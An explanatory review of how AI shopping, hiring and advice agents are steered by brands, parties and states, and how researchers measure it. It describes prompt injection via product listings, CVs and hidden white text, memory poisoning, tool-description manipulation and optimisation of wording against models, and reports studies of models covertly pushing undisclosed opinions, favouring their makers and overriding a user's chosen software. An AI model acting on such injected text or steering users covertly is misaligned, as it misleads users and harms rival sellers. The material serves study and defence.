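# Brand and political steering of AI agents' decisions, and how it is detected

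## How an AI agent chooses, and where someone can interfere

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user with tools such as web search, choosing among options as it works. People ask agents to compare washing machines, shortlist job applicants, find a flat, or explain which party's tax plan would suit them. Whoever the agent favors benefits, so brands, politicians, parties and states all have a motive to influence its answer. Steering means shifting an agent's ranking, score or recommendation toward the interests of someone, called the beneficiary, for reasons unrelated to the user's need. Website owners have tried to influence search engines in a similar way for decades. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) describes a newer version, in which services competing for an agent's choice inflate their metadata or publish synthetic content to affect a model's reasoning.

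So far, AI agents advise on purchases much more than they make them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) puts the orders that agents placed through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 at $20 million. Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period a year earlier. Because a person still makes the purchase, a beneficiary who wants to influence sales has to influence the advice for now. That person sees the agent's shortlist but not the items left off it.

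### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant for a good fitness watch under $100. Before the model behind the assistant reads that request, it reads the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator, the company that deploys the assistant. These instructions might set the tone, name the shops to search and rule out certain products. In a March 2026 account of its rules for model behaviour, OpenAI explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from those who build on its models and from users. Each instruction has an authority level, which determines which one takes precedence when two conflict.

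Saved memory can affect the choice next. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists memory and the user's custom instructions among the things that shape the results. For example, a user who once mentioned disliking clowns may see no clown costumes. A saved note that our buyer runs marathons, or prefers a certain brand, would silently affect the results in the same way. The assistant may also ask the buyer questions. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* describes a mode that asks about the user's needs, reads widely across the web, draws on past conversations and returns a buyer's guide within minutes.

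The agent needs a tool to search, and it may have several that do the same job. It picks one by reading short descriptions that the tools' makers wrote. Users seldom notice this choice, but it is as easy to influence as any other. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that after a small change to the wording of one tool's description, both models in that comparison used the tool more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical one.

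The tool then returns search results, reviews and product listings. A listing has a name, a price and a description, usually supplied by the seller. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT considers such data from merchants and other third parties, and OpenAI does not verify reviews and ratings. The page also lists, as a factor, answers the model generates before it looks at new search results, so its training influences the results even when it searches. OpenAI states that product results are not ads and that its partnerships do not influence them. This rules out paid placement but not other ways to get a better position.

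Finally, the agent compares the items. The experiments in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) focus on this step. An agent receives seven items with seller-written descriptions, ranks them all and gives each a score from 0 to 10. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) distinguishes an assistant that shows the user the two highest-ranked items from an agent that selects the top one but leaves the purchase to the user. Ranking second is therefore valuable to a seller only when the product shows two items.

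### Why a listing can act as an instruction

The model receives all of this material, from the operator's instructions to the seller's product copy, as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Tags mark the source of each part. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain that the tags should make the model give the system prompt priority over the user's message and treat text returned by a tool, such as a web page, as information, not instructions. Prompt injection is text in a tool's output that the model wrongly treats as an instruction.

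*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one applicant hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it. If the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction. Database software can prevent a similar attack, SQL injection, by guaranteeing that a user's input never runs as a command. The post argues that this defence does not carry over to language models, which have no separate handling for data and instructions and only predict the next token from the text so far.

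Ye and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the internal activity of several models. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which tag surrounded a passage. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When the researchers placed text in a user's style inside a tool's tags, the classifier mostly labelled it as the user's, because the style had overridden the tags. This confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

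Better labels offer only limited protection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and enforce no separation between them. The proof does not rule out prevention in other designs. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports a trial in which the system prompt, the user's input and the model's answer ran in separate streams. Two small models with this design, neither of which had security training, resisted injection better than matching single-stream models trained on the same data.

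Preventing all prompt injection would still leave much steering in place. A product description can improve an item's chances through praise or a doubtful endorsement, without giving the agent an instruction. The agent treats these claims as evidence about the product, which is how it should treat a product description.

### Five points of entry

The purchase above offers five places where an outsider or an insider can put a preference.

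| Point of entry | What the model takes from it | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Item and tool descriptions | Listings, job adverts, CVs, tool makers' blurbs | The seller, applicant or tool maker who writes them; the platform that hosts them |
| Web pages | Search results, reviews, news, social media posts | Anyone who can publish, including sellers, parties and states |
| Saved memory | Notes on the user's tastes and past requests | The user; the operator; outsiders whose text the agent reads and saves |
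| Operator instructions | The system prompt | The operator and its staff; a state or advertiser with influence over them |
| Training | Preferences and beliefs that the model brings to every task | The developer that trains the model; its staff; data suppliers; indirectly, anyone whose public text the developer collects |

The points where someone can interfere differ in how many people can use them and how many decisions they affect. A seller can rewrite its own listing in an afternoon, but the change affects only decisions where that listing is among the options. *SafeGEO* (2026) groups sellers' changes to such text by whether they alter the claims about the item, the apparent evidence for those claims, or the way the text is presented to the model. One technique it lists is passing off a seller's own material as an independent source. A political party or a state has no product listing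 to edit, so its natural route is web pages.

Interference with an agent's saved memory lasts beyond the conversation in which it happened. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) examines how posts that an agent reads during routine tasks can end up in its memory and affect later answers, for commercial, political or reputational ends. By then, the user can no longer see the original source. An operator can steer an assistant directly by editing the system prompt, which the model is supposed to follow, and a single edit reaches every user of that assistant. Changes to training affect every product that runs on the model. Few people control training directly, but developers gather much of their training text from the public web, so a patient publisher can get material into it.

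### What counts as steering

Measuring steering requires comparing two versions of the same decision. Let p₀ be the probability of an outcome, such as watch B ranking first, when nobody has intervened. Let p₁ be the probability of that outcome after one change, such as a new sentence in B's description, with the same request and the same competing watches in the same order. The effect of the intervention is p₁ − p₀. If B ranks first in 20% of runs without the new sentence and 35% of runs with it, the sentence raises B's probability of ranking first by 15 percentage points.

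The definition uses probabilities because an agent given identical inputs may pick B in one run and C in the next, so you can't tell from a single purchase whether anyone steered the agent. Davidson and colleagues ran 250 trials for each combination of model and item type.

A change in probability is not wrong in itself. When a seller adds a true and relevant fact, such as the battery life, p₁ should rise. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as a change in the model's selection caused by an addition that leaves the option's usefulness for the request about the same. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tests this distinction with pairs of tools whose descriptions share a functional core. The researchers can add a phrase of praise or a checkable specification, such as the grid resolution of a weather forecast, and use neutral filler to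 even out the length.

Usefulness is hard to define. Tang and colleagues address this by designing a recruitment task with a known correct answer. The best candidate meets all three hiring criteria and each rival meets exactly two, so a model that prefers an embellished rival has made a clear mistake. Choices in real shops and elections have no predetermined correct answer.

An agent can express its choice as a ranking, a score or a recommendation, and an intervention may change one without changing the others. A ranking puts options in order, such as seven fitness watches from best to worst, or the parties in an election by how well they fit a voter's priorities. A score rates each option separately, such as 7 out of 10 for the safety of a food supplement or 4 out of 10 for a minister's record on housing. A recommendation tells the user what to do, such as buy this watch or vote yes in the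 referendum. If a planted web page raises the minister's score from 4 to 5 but every rival scores above 6, the ranking doesn't change. Similarly, if the assistant recommends only the top two watches, moving a watch from seventh place to fifth doesn't change the recommendation.

### The top-k rate

Researchers therefore often count only the places that users are likely to look at. The top-k rate is the share of trials in which an item ranks in the first k places. Davidson and colleagues mostly use k = 2 with seven items. Every ranking fills both places, so the seven top-2 rates add up to 2 and average 2/7, or 28.6%.

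That average, k/N (here 2/7, or 28.6%), is a poor baseline for any particular item. Suppose watch B is cheap and well reviewed, and reaches the top two in 45% of untouched runs and 50% of runs after its seller rewrites the description. Measured against 28.6%, the rewrite seems to add 21.4 percentage points, but it adds only 5. If watch F rose from an untouched rate of 10% to 28.6%, it would look average even though its chances had nearly tripled. Steering shows as a departure from the item's own untouched rate, so Davidson and colleagues measure that rate instead of assuming k/N.

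Untouched rates, meaning how often an agent picks an item when no one has interfered, vary a great deal, and not only with quality. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) offered three models the same eight fitness watches in random positions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. An even split would be 12.5%. Position also matters. In one of Davidson and colleagues' conditions, supplements carried an added claim that had little effect by itself for most models. These supplements reached the top two in 39% of trials when they were at the top of the list and in 15% when they were at the bottom. An untouched rate therefore applies only to a particular item, position, set of rivals and model.

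The top-k rate can also hide movement in both directions. Davidson and colleagues split it into an entry rate e, the share of items outside the top k that the intervention brings in, and an exit rate x, the share inside that it pushes out. With an untouched rate b, the new rate is

b(1 − x) + (1 − b)e.

If b = 30% over 250 trials, the item starts in the top two in 75 of them. If it then drops out in 40% of those 75 trials and enters in 20% of the other 175, it drops out 30 times and enters 35 times. Its rate rises by only 2 points, to 32%, although the outcome changed in 65 trials. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because a model whose answers vary between runs will move a few items in or out of the top two without any intervention. A second set of runs without the intervention would show how many.

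### Merit, ordinary bias or an injected preference

These measurements assume that somebody can run the decision both ways, but a user, journalist or regulator usually has only the answer the agent gave. Suppose an agent puts the same brand first in 70 of 100 requests for a fitness watch. The brand may make the best watch for the money. The model may have an ordinary bias, which is a preference for a brand or a party that it acquired in training without anyone planting it for their own benefit. Or somebody may have placed an injected preference in a listing, a web page, the memory, the system prompt or the training data. The count alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart, and plain error makes it harder still. In a Visa test of 22 shopping agents, reported by Wahba, only 57% of shopping trips ended in a purchase or even a suggestion that suited the shopper. The user can't rely on the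 agent's own account of its choice either. When Davidson and colleagues compared models' stated reasons with the measured change in rank, the two disagreed in about 30% of cases. The causes can also coincide. A seller with the best watch can still doctor its listing, and a check of the watch's quality would then clear a brand that had cheated.

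## Brand and political preferences that models have without tampering

Most language models name Nike when asked for a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models such questions about 42 product categories. When asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, models chose the brand they usually named in only 31% of cases. They also tended to switch to the same brands. In 26 categories, the brand picked most often differed from the brand named most often, and the switch was usually from a market leader to a smaller or more specialised brand, such as from Chrome to Firefox or from Google to DuckDuckGo. One brand received at least 60% of the answers in the average category, however Parikh worded the request for a choice.

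As with the fitness watches, an even split would be the wrong baseline here. The rate at which a model names a brand would also be a wrong baseline, because it changes with the wording of the request. Agreement among rival companies' models suggests a shared cause, such as overlapping training text, more than a seller tampering with one of them. But a seller could still have put material on the public web, where all the companies could have collected it.

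### How training produces a preference

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. If a brand appears often in that text, that alone can lead the model to choose it. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that when products looked identical, well-known brands completely dominated the recommendations of three commercial models.

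Models' preferences among news outlets seem to depend on how writers describe an outlet as well as how often they mention it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, searched ten collections of training text for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for films. Eight models' preferences followed critics' acclaim in a way that the films' public visibility could not explain, and the tendency grew stronger with scale.

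The language of a request can change which suppliers a model names. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that global suppliers dominated the answers to English questions. When asked in the local language about the same product category, the same model named a local supplier in every run.

After pretraining, developers teach the model to answer questions by having it imitate example answers. They then show it pairs of answers, one marked as better, and adjust the model toward the better one. People originally made these judgments, which is why the method is often called human feedback, but other language models now make many of them.

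Parikh followed brand preferences through these stages in three families of open models. Pretraining had already tied certain brands to advice. One model, before any further training, completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Imitating example answers barely changed which brand the models picked from a short list. Training on pairs then raised the share of the brand that models tend to recommend, relative to the one they tend to name, by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points. (When Parikh sampled full answers from one of the three, the change appeared only at the next stage, reinforcement learning.)

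The pairs themselves contained almost no brands. Parikh searched 260,000 of them for recommendations in the 26 categories where the pick had moved, and found only three in which the better answer named the brand that models came to favour. Parikh suspects that the shift came from the judges that graded the answers, because a model that learns a judge's general standard for a good answer may also apply it when choosing shoes or browsers. In the one family where GPT-4o had graded all the answers, training moved the picks toward GPT-4o's favourite brands by 8 points. The other two families had no single judge, and a similar test on them found no clear movement. All three families come from one laboratory, so other developers' models may acquire brand preferences differently. Still, a brand preference that appears late in training does not by itself show tampering, since it can arise when nobody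 put the brand in the data for that stage.

Developers affect these preferences whenever they choose data, judges and example answers, even when they aren't thinking about brands. Khan and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained Llama model, one from Meta and one from DeepSeek. The two versions differed markedly in which sources they preferred.

### When a source's name outweighs the content

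Khan and colleagues call such leanings latent source preferences, and tested for them in twelve models from six providers. They gave a model two news stories with the same meaning, attached a different outlet's name to each, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They balanced the order of the stories, so a model that judged only the text would have chosen each outlet about half the time. Larger models showed strong preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on how the outlets ranked. A model's answer when asked directly which outlet it preferred did not reliably predict its choices in this test.

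The researchers then tested models on real news from AllSides, an aggregator that collects articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets about the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles. In separate runs, the researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Showing the names changed the choices substantially, and after a swap the choices tended to follow the names. Right-leaning articles that models had tended to pass over did well under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Part of what looks like a political preference in news selection is therefore a preference for particular outlets, on top of any preference about the content.

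In a further run, the prompt included an instruction not to favour any source. This had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Khan and colleagues conclude that such an instruction does not override large models' trust in certain sources.

Instructions worked much better when the researchers had models choose between Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time by default and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, possibly because prices gave it something definite to compare. An instruction to avoid bias doesn't give a model a new way to judge quality, so if the model already uses the outlet's name to estimate quality, it has no other standard to use instead. The twelve models were mostly small and are no longer recent, so current ones may be better at following the instruction to avoid bias. Size alone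 seems unlikely to help, because the larger models had stronger preferences.

### What shoppers see

Many experiments of this kind reach models through an API, the connection that software developers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) also tested the websites that consumers use. The researchers selected 117 requests for product recommendations, such as a phone or a monitor, that real people had typed to chatbots. In September 2026 they sent each request three times, from the Netherlands, to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, to the matching APIs and to Google Search, which shows an AI Overview above some results. This produced 1,536 responses.

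The systems differed in how they presented recommendations. Among responses that named a product, 79% of ChatGPT's expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of AI Overviews'. ChatGPT also called a product the best in 73% of these responses, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

ChatGPT's confident picks were also the least stable. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of products they share by the number of distinct products across the two answers. For example, two lists of five that share two products contain eight distinct ones, so their overlap is 25%. When the researchers repeated a request, the average overlap was 17.8% for ChatGPT, 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14"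 as different products.

The systems also differed in their sources. For the same request, ChatGPT and Gemini shared only 5.4% of the websites they displayed, on average, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. The ten most frequent sites made up only 18% to 25% of all appearances, depending on the system. Editorial and review sites accounted for over half of the sites ChatGPT displayed, while AI Overviews drew more on forums, retailers and manufacturers.

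The audit measured the concentration of websites, not brands. Models' choice of brand may be steadier than their choice of product, since an answer can switch from one Samsung phone to another and still benefit Samsung. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) examined brands in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, putting more than 2,000 questions on ten topics, including hotel chains and electric cars, to GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. The questions reflected different kinds of user, such as people on a tight budget or people concerned about the environment. GPT and Gemini markedly favoured American names whatever the type of user, while DeepSeek's answers were more balanced.

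One ChatGPT answer is thus poor evidence of tampering, and repeating the request through the API doesn't fix this. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical requests to a chatbot's website and its API moments apart, the two shared only 12.0% of displayed sites for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. A baseline has to come from the same product the user used. Models also don't always search the web when they can. In a check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 had access to web search but answered the questions in all 42 categories from memory.

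### Advice that leans toward the model's own opinion

Political preferences are harder to assess because many political questions have no correct answer. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) therefore first established which side each model takes. They gave six models 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The rest concerned moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. Each question came with two opposing positions, and the model had to choose one. The researchers repeated this six times and treated the result as the model's side.

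In new conversations, a user then mentioned the question, said which position they were leaning toward, and asked for help thinking it through. The researchers ran this once for each leaning, with three samples of each. Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score means that the reply supports the model's own side. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans toward the model's side and s₂ the score when the user leans against it. Then

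own influence = (s₁ + s₂)/2 and user influence = (s₁ − s₂)/2.

A model that argues fully for its own side whatever the user thinks scores +4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and its user influence is 0. A model that simply agrees with the user scores +4 and then −4, so its own influence is 0 and its user influence is 4.

| Model | Own influence | User influence | Replies with no verdict | Critical replies that disclosed a view |
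|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

The first three columns of figures cover public policy, and the last covers all the topics. Grok pushed its own position hardest. All its replies on student debt began with "No", whether the user favoured or opposed cancellation. Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly reinforced the user's existing view, and Claude Sonnet and Muse usually declined to reach a verdict. The models pushed their own side least on politics and most on moral questions.

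Across all topics, replies were also more likely to criticise the user's position one-sidedly when the user disagreed with the model (46%) than when the user agreed (16%). In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had its own view, so a user could easily mistake such a reply for a neutral assessment.

A model's advice may not reveal its own political preferences. When the researchers forced models to choose a side on policy questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Claude Sonnet on 4%, although the two gave similar advice. Ministral's advice followed the user's politics almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier using its internal activity could identify the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

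Common tests of political even-handedness ask a model to argue each side of an issue. They would have missed all this, because the six models argued either side at almost full strength. The study is limited in that it used one English wording for each type of request, its users always stated a leaning, and no human graders checked the scores. Pradhan and colleagues call the undisclosed pull covert steering. They attribute the differences between models to training, "deliberately or not", and don't suggest that anyone planted the opinions for gain.

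### Whether assistants favour their makers

Of those who could benefit from a model's preferences, only its developer always has access to its training, so people are especially suspicious when a model favors its developer's products. The evidence for such favoritism is mixed. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

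In programming, the choice of a supplier can bind a customer for years. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 20 programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as storage or translation, that several companies offered in comparable form. Each model's maker sold such services or had close ties to a company that did. Because any model might choose a popular service, they also tested three models with no known tie to the suppliers and subtracted the rate at which those models chose the same company's services. For example, if Amazon's model used Amazon's services in 40% of programs and the unaffiliated models did so in 25%, the bias would be 15 percentage points.

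Six of the ten models showed a significant bias toward services from affiliated companies, of up to 18.8 points. The bias reached 39.2 points when the models worked as agents to build a ten-file project. An early choice of one company's service also tended to lead to more of that company's services. In the strongest case, once the first file used the affiliated company's service, that company's services filled 90.3% of the later, unrelated roles the researchers checked.

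In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found that telling a model which company's assistant it is can make it favour that company. Through the API, GPT-4o had no reliable information about which model it was, and it showed no preference for its own name. One line in the system prompt telling it that it was ChatGPT produced a strong preference for ChatGPT, and a line telling it that it was Gemini reversed the preference. The assigned identity also affected practical judgments, such as how safe a medical chatbot was. As ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the chatbot's safety at 4.77 out of 7 if it ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. As Gemini, it gave 4.57 and 5.12. Across several such decisions, GPT-4o and a Gemini model favoured the option that matched their assigned identity 65.6% of the time, and 64.9% of the time when instructed to be neutral and unbiased.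 Operators routinely tell an assistant its name, so they can direct a general association between "self" and "good" toward one company without intending to.

Models can also favour the company that made them when they discuss bad news about it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, having registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. They measured how much more favourably each company's models treated its own controversies than those of the other companies, adjusting for differences between stories and between models. On a scale where 1 would mean total partiality, xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. They found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

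Finke and Casper offer three explanations. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect the company. It may have caused the effect by accident, for example by training on its employees' writing. Or the model may have developed the tendency independently, to preserve or promote itself. The results fit all three explanations, but only deliberate training would make this an injected preference. At each of the four companies whose models showed the effect, the newest model was the least partial. Newer models may really be less partial, or they may be better at recognising a test.

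### When a preference serves the user and when it harms

A lopsided recommendation can be correct, as when one watch best meets the user's request. Reputation is also useful evidence when a buyer can't check how long a product will last or a reader can't check a report. Khan and colleagues found that models often use reputation sensibly. The models they tested favoured the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons involving medical papers but in 19% of those involving computer vision. A model should also prefer the better-supported of two factual claims, even if one political party makes that claim more often.

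Models should favor better evidence over reputation when they have it. In *Incumbent Advantage*, well-known brands stopped dominating as soon as the products differed in any sign of quality, and the products' attributes explained 82% of the variation in rankings. A brand preference that only breaks ties does the buyer little harm, although it may lose an unknown rival the sale. In the AllSides experiment, by contrast, the outlet's name changed the models' choice even though they were given the article. A likely reason is that the quality of journalism is harder to assess than a product's rating or price.

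Shared preferences also make a second opinion less useful. A careful shopper may ask another assistant and treat its agreement as independent confirmation. If both models learned the same preferences from similar text and similar judges, the second answer adds little, and neither model will recommend a good product that falls outside those preferences.

On political questions with no correct answer, people reasonably disagree about whether an adviser should challenge a user or defer to them. Pradhan and colleagues take no side, but they object to models concealing their opinions, because users can't allow for an opinion they don't know about. Claude Sonnet's higher rate of disclosure indicates that models can argue for a view while disclosing that they have one.

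The harm is clearest when a model overrides a choice the user has already made. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to fix a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech-recognition tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. This may reflect a habit that competitors' models share rather than a preference that someone at Google planted. When the team had seven models from six developers write speech-recognition programs from scratch, over 78% of the results used Google's services. For DeepSeek-V2.5, the share was 98.6%.

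## Steering through product listings and tool descriptions

A company that models do not already favour can still try to influence an agent by editing its own listing. Tool developers, job applicants and researchers whose papers an AI reviewer may score have the same opportunity, because they also write much of the text the agent bases its choice on.

### Three ways to write for a model

The crudest technique is to include an instruction to the model, such as "put this product first." This can work because models don't reliably distinguish the user's text from text in a document, as Ye and colleagues found. The writer can also hide the instruction from people, for example by printing it in white on a white page, since a model that reads the extracted text receives the words without their colour.

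Persuasive cues are claims that an item is popular, that an expert endorses it or that the offer ends soon. They contain no instructions. Such claims often accompany good products in training text, so it's reasonable for a model to give them some weight. But the model usually can't check them during the task, and a seller can publish pages elsewhere that seem to confirm them. The cues do harm when they outweigh facts that matter more to the request.

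Sellers can also find effective wording by repeated testing. They try many versions of a description against a model and keep the most successful one. For sample requests q₁ to qₙ, they look for the description d that maximises

(1/n) × [P(agent picks the item | q₁, d) + … + P(agent picks the item | qₙ, d)].

Someone can search for wording that steers an agent without knowing why it works. With access to the model's weights, they can calculate which token changes would make the agent more likely to choose a product or tool, though the resulting text may be gibberish to a person. Without the weights, they can observe the agent's choices and have a second language model propose revisions. Either method may produce an instruction, a cue or plain prose, depending on what the model responds to.

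Three papers from 2024 began this line of research. According to *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Kumar and Lakkaraju used a model's weights to find tokens that promoted a chosen product, while Pfrommer and colleagues had a second model refine the injected text using only the target system's outputs. In the third paper, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr analysed sellers' incentives as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by manipulating AI search whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none did.

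### An instruction in a shoe listing

Google's Agent Payments Protocol is designed to let agents buy things safely. It produces three digitally signed records: what the user wants, what is in the cart, and the user's permission to pay. The signatures stop anyone from altering an order after the user has approved it. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether the signatures also protect the choice of product.

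The researchers built their own shopping agent on the protocol, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten runs with clean listings, no unsuitable product came first. They then placed an instruction in one product's description, and in ten further runs that product came first every time. In six of those ten, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user wanted, such as a preferred brand. The payment records stayed valid throughout, because they certify that the user approved the order, and the injected text had changed the ranking before that approval.

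Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%. A more serious limitation is that the experiment used one request and one model, which is now more than a year old. Whatever the exact rate, the experiment still exposes a design flaw. A user who signs for the cart sees the shoes in it but not the better pair that the agent ranked lower.

Models respond very differently to inserted instructions. In a shopping task designed by Tang and colleagues, one product meets every requirement in the request and each rival misses one. The researchers add text to a rival's listing and measure how often the model still picks the right product. A blunt instruction to buy the rival cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 86.5% to 40.5% and GPT-4o's from 86% to 77.5%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy barely changed, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 92.5% to 97%, possibly because the instruction made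 the rival look suspicious. But when the task was to pick the best of several research papers, an instruction lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 14 points.

### Whether the text reaches the model

In these experiments, the model always reads the doctored listing. A large shop must first search its catalogue, and any change to a listing can affect whether the search finds it. Yin and colleagues therefore tested seven attack methods on a three-stage system. A search engine retrieves ten products from an Amazon collection, a language model reorders them and passes on the top five, and the model then recommends three. The researchers doctored products ranked tenth, which normally would not have reached the last stage. They ran each attack once with the product guaranteed a place among the ten, and once with the search repeated on the altered text.

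A fixed instruction put the product among the three recommendations in 43.5% of cases when its place in the search results was guaranteed, but in only about 15% when the search ran again. The added text diluted the words that matched the request, so the search engine dropped about 40% of these products before any model read them. The three methods that used persuasive text refined by a second language model did much better with the full search, succeeding in 40% to 54% of cases. One of them did slightly better than with a guaranteed place, because its text repeated the buyer's request, which raised its search ranking. A real seller would have to guess the request to do the same.

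The three methods that used the model's weights rarely succeeded. They succeeded in under 3% of cases even when the product's place was guaranteed, so the search engine can't have caused their failure, although Yin and colleagues present it as a collapse under realistic conditions.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to actual shops. Both language-model stages used Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers picked partly because it is easy to attack. The products also had no ratings or sales records, which are hard for sellers to forge and might have counteracted the text. The comparison between methods still matters for shoppers, because crude instructions often make a product harder to find, while persuasive text that stays on topic gets through. However, a small filter that the researchers trained on such texts recognised nearly all of them. Search offers no protection when an agent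 compares only three quotes or five tools, because the agent reads all of them.

### Popularity, authority and close contests

Tang and colleagues also tested persuasive cues. When they added a claim of very high sales to a product that missed one of the shopper's requirements, the accuracy of four models fell by a reported 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points, though the paper's accuracies for Gemini 3 Pro (84% before and 55.5% after) imply a fall of 28.5. The extra length doesn't explain this, since an irrelevant sentence in the same place changed accuracy by at most 7 points and raised it as often as it lowered it. High sales are weak evidence of quality and could reasonably settle a choice between equally suitable products, but here the claim led models to overlook something the shopper had asked for.

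Other cues had smaller or less consistent effects on shopping. Attributing the product to a prestigious brand lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 10 points. A limited-time offer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points but hardly affected the other three models. In hiring, a made-up recommendation from a senior figure lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 42 points. This result is harder to interpret because an irrelevant sentence alone reduced it by 9 to 29 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on unaltered applications varied from 56.5% to 91% between comparisons.

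The effect of these additions depends on how closely matched the options are. Tang and colleagues repeated the hiring task with GPT-4o while varying the quality of the weaker candidates. When the best candidate met three criteria and the rivals met two, an instruction in a rival's application cut accuracy from 85% to 61.5%. When the rivals met only one, accuracy stayed at 99%. The other cues also had almost no effect in this easier version.

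As with brand preferences that only break ties, the harm falls mainly on rival sellers, who may lose many sales because competing products are often nearly equal. The result also means an experiment with one obviously superior option could make a model look robust when it isn't.

### What repeated testing finds

Generative engine optimisation means writing or altering content so that AI systems cite or recommend it more often. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) introduced a testbed for it with 13,746 shopping requests adapted from Reddit posts, each paired with ten Amazon listings. For each of 2,000 requests, a language model rewrote one listing without seeing the request and was instructed to keep to the facts. Five other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the ten listings before and after the rewrite, and the researchers averaged the change in rank.

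Sellers can get some benefit without any expertise. When the researchers simply asked a model to rewrite a description so that it would rank higher, the listing rose by an average of 0.56 places with GPT-5 and 0.57 with Claude, but fell by 0.36 with GPT-4o-mini. The standard errors imply that individual listings often moved much further than these averages, with a standard deviation of about three places, although part of that is presumably variation between runs.

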